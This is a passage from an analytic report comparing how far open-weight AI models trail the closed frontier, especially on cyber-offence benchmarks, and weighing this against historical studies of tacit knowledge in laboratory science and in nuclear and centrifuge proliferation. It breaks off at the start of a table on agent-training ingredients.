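The most recent estimates put open-weight models about three to seven months behind the closed frontier. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Raschka's figure of about three months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, comes from a general index.

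The difference between these two figures does not measure how much more slowly agents spread. Barry's figure covers a single subject, and the index covers only security tests. Raschka chose Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time, but the result is one overall score that does not separate agents from narrow skills. The figures also concern different models.

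Comparisons by a single tester reduce some of these problems, but they conflict. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at four months in May 2026, two to three months shorter than its October figure for security. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose lag was two months shorter in security than overall. Results for the same model can also differ between testers. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall (reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), while AISI put it five months behind on narrow security tasks.

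Another estimate for security uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which found open models about 5.7 months behind the leading ones. The leading models' time horizon for attacks was also doubling every 5.7 months, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long.

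In the same study, raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, as much as the leaders had been gaining in ten months. If leaders and followers benefit differently from a larger budget, changing the budget could alter the measured lag by several months.

The measured lag can also depend on whether testers look for equal scores or for a particular ability. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build such attacks. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it, so it followed Mythos Preview by at most four and a half months.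 It may still have been worse than Mythos Preview at building such attacks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

The newest evidence on long tasks comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so the lag on these long attacks was about four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch, or about five if measured to the release of its weights. The lag for GLM-5.2 on AISI's earlier network was 6.7 months. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the new networks.

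Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the general index when its weights came out. Its lag on long attacks was therefore two to three months longer than its overall lag, which on its face supports the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly. But Moonshot may have deliberately caused some of the difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A model with less training in attacks could fall behind on a simulated network even if it were close to the frontier at carrying out long tasks.

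Kimi K3.1 Pro did better still on Artificial Analysis's other composite, the Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half the score. Willison reported that it scored 55 in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while three other leading closed models (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1) each scored 53. Dborin had extrapolated this index's trend to a lag of zero on 3 December 2026, but doubted the forecast because the other measures showed no such trend. If followers were generally weaker at agentic tasks, they should do worse, not better, on an index weighted towards agents.

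The lag seems to depend more on a test's subject than on whether the work is agentic. Followers are closest in coding, including some long projects, and further behind in security and hard mathematics. Where the same model lags further on long tasks than on short ones, as on AISI's networks, the difference is about two months, too small to be sure of with so few networks. None of these results gives a separate lag for law, accounting or healthcare, where Lambert expects the longest lags.

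## Tacit knowledge in studies of science

The argument's first premise, that tacit know-how spreads slowly, comes from studies of scientists trying to repeat one another's work. These studies give good evidence that know-how often passes from person to person, but weaker evidence that it spreads slowly. In the best-known slow case, Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement, but the group that finally succeeded did so only about a year after it began exchanging visits with the Russians.

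### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known statement of it, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave cycling as an example. People can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Similarly, a medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but students have to learn to recognise them at the bedside.

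Polanyi expected the objection that people teach such skills all the time. He replied that teaching works only because pupils discover for themselves what the teacher could not put into words. He accepted that an observer could identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this could help in training.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies can do. Skilled typists, for example, slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, although a machine could do the same typing by rule. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but deciding whether a loaf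 is good enough depends on what people in that society accept.

Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but sees no way at present to spell out the third. He points out that all three seem the same to someone who lacks them, because in each case that person has to spend time with someone who knows. Newcomers may therefore have needed personal contact even to learn things that someone could have written down. Collins now believes that much of what the scientists in his first study lacked was only relational.

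### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

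The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. They learned through visits, phone calls or staff moves, and often had to go back with more questions after a first attempt failed. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The teacher also needed practical experience. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

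In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one thing a visitor to a lab with a working laser would pick up. The laser's circuit diagram did not show where to put a large, heavy capacitor. People working only from the diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

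*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge, since at first nobody knew that the length of the wire mattered. But the example shows that people can pass on a crucial detail through copying even when neither side understands it. Copying by eye was unreliable, though. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

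Rivalry caused some of the delay. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. One British laboratory could not machine its electrodes as precisely as its scientists thought necessary. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

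Teaching in person also takes up experts' time. One of the inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year.

Even so, the laser did not spread very slowly. Within eighteen months of the first news, the seven British laboratories had built one or were doing so. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins mentions these two when he allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without even reading about it.

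### Measuring sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a more extreme delay. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists in the United States, Britain and Australia wanted to confirm this because sapphire looked promising for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

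The experimenters hung the crystal in a loop of thread, set it vibrating and timed the decay. Any friction between crystal and thread drained energy and made the reading too low. The Russians had published that grease on the thread was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but they could not describe the right amount exactly. One experienced experimenter judged it by looking at the band of grease that the thread left on the crystal.

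In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent another three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a crystal that Chekhov later said was poor. After another week with Chekhov in June 1999, they got a reading of more than 100 million. By September, one of them had repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

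The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned from Chekhov was patience. They had been inclined to accept a low reading if it stayed the same for a morning, whereas Chekhov would make tiny adjustments for days before believing it. He also had tricks for getting through more attempts, such as accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time.

The twenty-year figure exaggerates how slowly the skill spread. The Cold War had limited contact, some Western scientists doubted the Russian results, and the Russians had hinted that their crystals might be special. The Glasgow group ruled out special crystals as the explanation by getting a similar result with American-grown sapphire. Nothing in Collins's account suggests that Western groups had been trying for all twenty years. An Australian group also briefly reported an independent success in July 1999, using tungsten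 wire instead of thread, so groups could succeed without learning from the Russians.

### Repeating an old experiment from its text

*Practicing virology* (Scholthof, Washington and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of plant biologists tried to repeat an experiment that the virologist Francis Holmes had published in 1934, with no chance to visit his laboratory. Holmes rubbed tobacco mosaic virus onto the leaves of Tabasco peppers. The leaves developed tiny dead spots and then dropped off, leaving the plant free of the virus.

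The biologists could only partly repeat Holmes's experiment. They had to guess the soil, the fertiliser and the exact age of the plants because his paper did not give enough detail. Such gaps are normal, because the methods section of a scientific paper is usually only an overview, as *Restricted Science* points out. Rubbing the leaves also damaged them so much that the biologists had trouble counting the spots. They solved this by using a modern version of the virus that glows under ultraviolet light.

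Missing skill and changed materials both contributed to the problem. The Tabasco seed sold today almost certainly differs from the seed Holmes used.

### Four obstacles that people call tacit

People use "tacit" for at least four different obstacles. The table gives an example of each, with rough estimates of speed based on the cases in this section.

| Obstacle | Example | What removes it | Likely speed |
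|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is keeping it secret | The TEA laser before 1970 | Disclosure, a leak, a staff move or independent discovery | Almost immediate once someone tells |
| Nobody has published it | Electrodes that did not need precise machining | A phone call, a visit or a fuller article | Days to months |
| It is written down but hard to absorb | A long laboratory manual | Training and practice | Weeks to years |
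| Nobody can fully write it down | The right amount of grease on a thread | Working with an expert, or equipment that makes the skill unnecessary | Months to a year with contact, perhaps decades without |

Collins's relational kind covers the first two obstacles. Including secrets makes "tacit" a very broad term, since a secret recipe may be explicit to the person who holds it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that such cases reveal ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Knowing which obstacle applies is more useful for estimating how long a lead will last than knowing whether the knowledge counts as tacit, because a single leak can end a lead that depends on a secret but not one that depends on years of practice.

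Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to transfer in a form the recipient can use. The term covers all four obstacles. The cost can come from the information itself, from the holder's wish to protect it, or from how little the recipient already knows, so the same information can be sticky for one company and not for another. Von Hippel expects companies to solve problems where the sticky information already is, because moving the work can be cheaper than moving the information.

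### Objections to the premise

When scientists cannot repeat a result, they may lack the skill, or the original result may be wrong. It is hard to tell which, because they need to know the right answer to judge whether the experiment was done properly, and they need a properly done experiment to find the right answer. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 attempts to repeat studies in psychology and related fields, and found that some of the researchers had suspected from the start that the original result was false.

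*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* examined an earlier set of psychology replications, whose organisers had rated how much expertise each study required. Studies that required at least moderate expertise mostly produced effects close to zero when repeated, while the easier studies showed a markedly different pattern. This could be because the replicators lacked the necessary skill or because the original findings were less reliable.

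The TEA laser largely avoids this problem, because everyone could see that other laboratories had working lasers. Likewise, anyone can test a released AI model and confirm that it has an ability. Knowing that something is possible also helps people catch up, including in AI, because they at least know that their efforts are not hopeless. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did.

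**People write down know-how when they have a reason to.** One example is gene cloning, which means isolating a gene and copying it in bacteria. In the late 1970s only a few laboratories could clone animal genes, and they shared tricks by letter and phone. When Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory offered a course in 1980, 172 people applied for 16 places. Two of the instructors and a colleague then wrote a manual, *Molecular Cloning*, published in 1982, five years after scientists had cloned the first complete mammalian gene. It sold more than 5,000 copies in its first month, and users reported that its recipes nearly always worked.

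Laboratories using the manual still needed practice, and they tested its recipes and adapted them to their own materials. Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, notes that biologists know that written instructions do not describe exactly what they do at the bench. The TEA laser eventually had a detailed guide too, with scale drawings and part numbers. Before following it, one American laboratory phoned its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

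A company with a valuable lead has less reason than a laboratory that runs courses to write a manual for outsiders. The gene-cloning example therefore shows how quickly know-how can spread when experts want to share it, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly know-how spreads when companies are competing.

**Kits and instruments can replace skill.** By 1974 companies were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a piece of DNA many times, also became a commercial product. But Jordan and Lynch (1998), in *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, found that PCR was reliable and standardised in some workplaces and often troublesome in others. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that kits cannot replace the skills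 people gain through trial and error or by working under an expert.

Kits seem to spread the use of a technique faster than the ability to improve it. A laboratory that buys a laser can run experiments straight away, but it has not learned how to design a better laser. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without having learned how to build a better one.

### What this predicts for software

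None of these studies was about software, so they can only suggest what to expect there. Software should be easier to copy than a laser or a sapphire measurement, because computers can record almost everything they do, including every version of the code, every setting and the results of every run. Copying software involves no equivalent of judging grease by eye. If a detail is crucial, as the short wire was, a copy of the files will include it even if nobody has noticed that it matters.

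The record can also show how difficult the work was. Collins wanted experimenters to publish the number of attempts they needed, so that others would know how long to keep trying. A software team's logs can contain that information without extra effort.

A complete record helps only those who can see it. If the leading AI developers keep their files private, secrecy and lack of publication, the first two obstacles in the table, hold outsiders back more than any limit on what people can write down. The developers' lead could then end suddenly if the files leaked, or shrink as staff who remembered which methods had worked changed jobs.

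The files would still lack some know-how. Logs show what a team tried, but often not why the team chose it or which ideas it dismissed without testing. A newcomer also cannot learn from them when to distrust a disappointing result and keep going, which the Glasgow physicists learned from Chekhov. This judgement matters most when a team attempts something new. A follower that obtained a leader's files could therefore match the leader's current model quickly, yet fall behind again on the next one unless it also hired or trained people with the same experience.

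## Tacit knowledge in the history of nuclear weapons and other complex arms

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the atomic bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. The Soviet team worked from stolen documents, and the British team included scientists who had helped the Americans. Both took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to build it. This delay is weaker evidence than it seems that know-how spreads slowly even when plans spread quickly, because both countries also had to produce their own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. That would have taken years however skilled their designers were.

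### The case for "uninventing" the bomb

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the best-known study of the subject, an article he had written with Graham Spinardi the year before. The two Edinburgh social scientists were arguing against the common belief that humanity can never unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. They reasoned as follows:

1. Documents preserve explicit knowledge, but tacit knowledge survives only while people practise it and teach it to others.
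2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as documents.
3. Anyone who lacks the tacit part has to re-create it, and this need not be any easier than creating it the first time.

If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, a later government would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it, even with complete records. This claim goes further than saying that tacit know-how spreads slowly, since it implies that a follower may need as long as the leader did.

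MacKenzie and Spinardi expected only a partial loss of knowledge. Later designers would at least know that a bomb was possible, and they could learn related skills in the nuclear power industry. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since developed the idea, but treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and political meaning.

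### What the designers said

Physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the fissile material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because there would be too little to do. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

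MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories to find out whether design still depended on skill decades later. They asked only about unclassified matters, such as how designers learned and made decisions. The designers said that theory, computer simulations and tests left many questions open, which they settled by judgement. One had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

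New designers learned by working beside senior ones. Someone with a good background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and no more than eighty at the peak in the 1970s.

Factories depended on judgement too, because their documents were never complete enough to guarantee identical weapons. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a particular nick or scratch on a component mattered.

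Designers relied on nuclear tests to correct their judgement and their software. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, between 10% and 30% of American tests checked the simulation programs rather than a particular weapon. A three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 showed on a small scale what might happen without tests. Some senior staff left, and their younger colleagues came to trust the programs more. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. But that error could have been in the programs before the pause, so it is better evidence of overconfidence than of lost skill.

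Many of the interviewees had a reason to stress the need for judgement, because they opposed a ban on testing and this need was an argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this possible bias seriously, but found that the minority who favoured a ban agreed about the role of tacit knowledge. The computing specialists, who might have wanted to promote their programs, also did not claim that the programs were enough on their own.

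A bigger problem with using the interviews to predict how fast weapons spread is that almost all the designers had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so the interviews are better evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier than to reach a basic level.

### The first five nuclear powers

Five countries tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964. The start dates in the table are approximate, and come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

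| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy, but no contact with American designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written partly from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
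| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little, despite Soviet training and equipment |

The Soviets got their description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist in the British mission to Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, chose to copy that bomb because he thought it safer than relying on his own team's design. He asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later recalled that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce the experimental work. It did save effort elsewhere, because it gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

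Britain had far more personal contact but did no better. More than twenty of its scientists had been at Los Alamos, and Fuchs helped record what they remembered. Together they knew a great deal about the finished bomb, but often not how to make its parts. Planners in 1944 had assumed that a research establishment of fewer than 400 people could cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons. The British had also changed the design they meant to copy because of worries about safety.

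The Chinese had almost no such contact, and remembered their Soviet weapons advisers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Chinese programme employed several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

France was as fast as Britain without any known help with design, and China took nearly twice as long. There are only five cases, and the countries differed in many other ways, so there is no clear relationship between contact with an earlier team and speed.

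MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the later programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the necessary judgement is as hard to acquire as they argue. The cost of fissile material may explain this, since it gave every team a reason to prepare far more thoroughly than necessary.

Most of the countries that followed the United States also moved quickly from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for this second step. Each team's own experience, and the knowledge that someone else had succeeded, would also have helped.

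### Taking the materials out of the question

Livermore comes closest to showing how much know-how matters on its own. When it opened in September 1952, it could use the national stock of fissile material and read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the test tower standing. A third, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

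Livermore was well funded and had the documents and materials, but it still needed two and a half years. Its failures were partly due to its choice to take on the harder task of trying new designs instead of copying its rival's. Bad feeling between the laboratories also made it difficult for staff to learn from each other in person.

Livermore later ran an experiment that also removed access to the documents and the factory. In the spring of 1964, it asked three young postdoctoral physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that the laboratory chose them precisely because they knew nothing about the subject. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb.

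The designers, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, are named on a report from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called. It is dated December 1966, about two and a half years after the experiment began. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records. According to the encyclopedia article *Nth Country Experiment*, the Livermore designer who edited the summary told two of the physicists that their design was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb.

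The experiment is good evidence that a few capable outsiders can work out the principles of a basic design. It is much weaker evidence about the tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi meant, because nobody had to build anything. The British veterans of Los Alamos also knew the principles, but still spent five years on practical problems.

### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, provides many more cases. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former adviser to the US State Department, studied its history in about twenty countries. He is the most important critic of the idea that the need for know-how still holds back the spread of nuclear weapons.

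In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp reports that groups of 10 to 20 engineers built centrifuge prototypes in one to two years. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 had no more than 15 technical staff and little relevant experience, and needed about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people. Fourteen of the twenty countries that acquired centrifuges developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help.

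Know-how about the gas centrifuge at first spread through people who had worked on it. Soviet engineers perfected the basic machine in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists, who went home in 1956. Within about a year, information from them had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. The US government then allowed the release of research reports on the machine, and by 1979 nine more countries had started programmes. Gene cloning followed the same pattern, with a manual making a technique more widely accessible after it had spread by personal contact.

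Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that basic centrifuges are now within reach of nearly all states. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* (2014) that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remains difficult, which seems to be why Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp still sees a use for technology controls against more advanced centrifuges and in countries with weak domestic institutions.

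Outside help was not always an advantage. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and supplier lists in 1975. He later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The designs were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was hard to make. Kemp thinks the designs probably made Pakistan slower than it would have been on its own, and that Khan's customers inherited the same problems.

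Kemp found only two countries, South Africa and Iraq, where foreign help was good enough and early enough to speed up the programme. In both cases it came from experienced German engineers. The contrast with Khan's help fits Collins's finding that laboratories trying to build a TEA laser needed contact with people who had already built one. But Khan was also selling a more difficult design, so missing know-how was not the only problem with his help.

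Pakistan had a similar experience with the bomb itself. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, yet Pakistan needed several years to make it work. One official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis doubts that Libya could have done much with the complete weapons system Khan apparently promised, since it is unclear who in Libya could have used it.

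### Help, management and skilled staff

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that nuclear assistance can slow a programme down. Equipment and plans are of little use to a team that lacks the skill to use them, and relying on a supplier can keep the team from acquiring that skill. The Khan cases are good examples. The German engineers in Iraq and South Africa are exceptions, but ones we would expect if hands-on experience is what matters.

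Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, puts more weight on management. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counted seven countries that had started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had started since, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans blames rulers who interfered with their scientists, set them against one another and demanded quick results.

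This record is striking because the relevant science had become easier to find. It is also hard to reconcile with the common fear, described in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), that North Korea and Iran could set off runaway proliferation. Bad management is one possible reason, but later programmes also faced tighter controls, more diplomatic pressure and sometimes military attack, and many of the countries best able to build a bomb had either done so already or decided not to.

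Studies of state biological weapons programmes reached similar conclusions about organisation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that programmes depended on stable teams whose members could learn from each other, and that secrecy and political interference often prevented this. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticised American threat assessments for focusing on materials and equipment while neglecting the skills and working conditions needed to use them. Both support the idea that good organisation is hard to buy, but work with living material varies in ways that running a copied program does not.

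Countries could also train people in neighbouring fields, which means a follower does not have to learn everything from the leader. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* asks where new nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. Civilian nuclear programmes are part of the answer. Dennis thinks India and Israel drew on theirs, and foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more capable even though it was not directed at weapons.

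### How much of the delay was know-how?

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell from the national programmes how long the design work alone would have taken, because each country was building up its supply of fissile material at the same time. This was usually the larger job. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, many times the number who worked on design. The table lists the signs of missing know-how alongside the other causes of delay.

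| Case | Signs of missing know-how | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Repeated much of the American experimental work | Had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war |
| Britain | Many practical problems despite having Los Alamos veterans | Spent less on fissile material, and other government bodies would not release skilled staff |
| France | Solving practical problems was the main task | Political opposition, and a belief, until Britain's test in 1952, that only superpowers could afford a bomb |
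| Livermore | Three poor results with documents and material supplied | Chose untried designs |
| Iraq | Bought advanced equipment but lacked skilled people | Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and war ended the programme in 1991 |

Livermore and the Nth Country Experiment each took two and a half years, and the centrifuge programmes took about two years on average. None of them had to wait for fissile material, so these times give a rough idea of how much delay was due to missing know-how. The tasks were different, and the times include ordinary work that even an expert would have had to do. Still, they suggest that a capable and well-supported team could usually make up for missing know-how in one to three years. The delays of ten years or more, as in Iraq, also had other causes, including poor organisation, bombing and war.

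This fits Dennis's judgement that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than something that stops a programme, but not the stronger claim that re-creating the knowledge takes as long as creating it. The Soviet Union did take longer than the United States, but its economy was in ruins, and most of the centrifuge teams had no comparable handicap.

### Why modern arms may be harder to copy

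Kemp's argument depends on nuclear weapons being an old technology, whose basic designs have stayed much the same while the abilities of states have grown. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, look instead at weapons that keep getting more complicated. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that imitation has become harder since the late nineteenth century, even though information now travels more easily.

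*Why China has not Caught up yet* challenges the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a country behind the leader can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. This worked reasonably well for Imperial Germany, which built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. China has had much more trouble building fighters to rival American stealth aircraft, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. According to the paper's abstract, the growing complexity of weapons has cancelled out the effects of easier communication.

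Complex weapons are hard to copy partly because the work depends on tacit knowledge. They combine many specialised systems, so a copier needs engineers who understand how each system works and affects the others. In an article for War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Gilli and Gilli (2019) add in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that a country with stolen designs still needs long and expensive trial and error. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) interviewed them about what this means for China.

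The columnist Robert Farley accepted the argument for the most advanced systems, which draw on a wide range of industries. But in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he questioned how far it applies to the many simpler weapons that countries copy from each other. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. To show how demanding such work is, they said that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

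Others have disputed the conclusion about China. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the theory in *Correspondence* (2019), which appeared in the same journal as the theory itself. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese technology was growing as fast as the country's economy and, unlike Soviet technology, might match America's. The Gillis also base a very general claim on two main cases, and Germany in 1906 was closer to Britain in industrial power than China was to the United States when China began work on stealth fighters.

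Kemp and the Gillis can both be right. The requirements for a basic centrifuge stay the same while the tools for building it improve each decade. But a country trying to match the newest American fighter can improve steadily and remain behind, because American fighters keep improving too. The need for know-how may therefore do little to stop countries from reaching an old level of ability while still helping the leaders keep their lead.

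### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The same distinction applies to agents. Any given level of agentic ability is a fixed target and should become easier to reach, as centrifuges did. But the fighter aircraft the Gillis studied are a better comparison for whether followers will close the gap with the frontier, because the frontier keeps moving.

The nuclear cases also give some support to Brown's view that developers of reasoning models already have much of what they need to build agents, because capable weapons teams often adapted skills from neighbouring fields.

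The nuclear comparison is weaker on speed. The nuclear cases suggest that acquiring know-how took a capable team one to three years, whereas the best open-weight models have recently been about three to seven months behind the leading models. AI developers can try things far more often than weapons designers, who had few tests and waited months for each. They can also hire people from their rivals, which governments tried hard to prevent in weapons laboratories. However, few people get to practise on the largest training runs because they cost so much.

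The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that model weights, unlike fissile material, can be copied. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, which took a national effort to turn into a weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights has a finished product that already contains the results of its designers' judgement, and can make as many copies as they like.

For the same reason, AI would be much harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. If every weapons designer retired, the existing bombs would age, and there might be nobody left who knew which faults mattered. AI model weights would still run on any suitable computer after every AI developer had retired, though the ability to build a better model would be lost.

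## Unpublished engineering knowledge and computing power in agent training

Public accounts of how developers train agents only partly support the argument's second premise, that agentic abilities depend on tacit know-how more than narrow skills do. Small unpublished details can make an agent's training fail or succeed, but they also mattered a great deal in training models to do mathematics, and developers just behind the frontier have published many of the details they found. Much of what the leaders keep private is material rather than know-how, such as practice tasks and records of customers' work. A rival with enough money and customers could produce its own.

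### Five ingredients

The first stage of training produces a base model, which can predict text but has had little practice at carrying out tasks. Turning it into a good agent takes at least five more things: training environments, reliable grading, stable trial-and-error training on a very large scale, a harness, and user feedback about where the agent fails in real work.

The table roughly shows what is public. Its last column uses the four obstacles from the studies of science: secrecy, lack of publication, difficulty absorbing what others have written, and skill that nobody can fully write down.

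| Ingredient | Public | Mostly private | Main obstacle for a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
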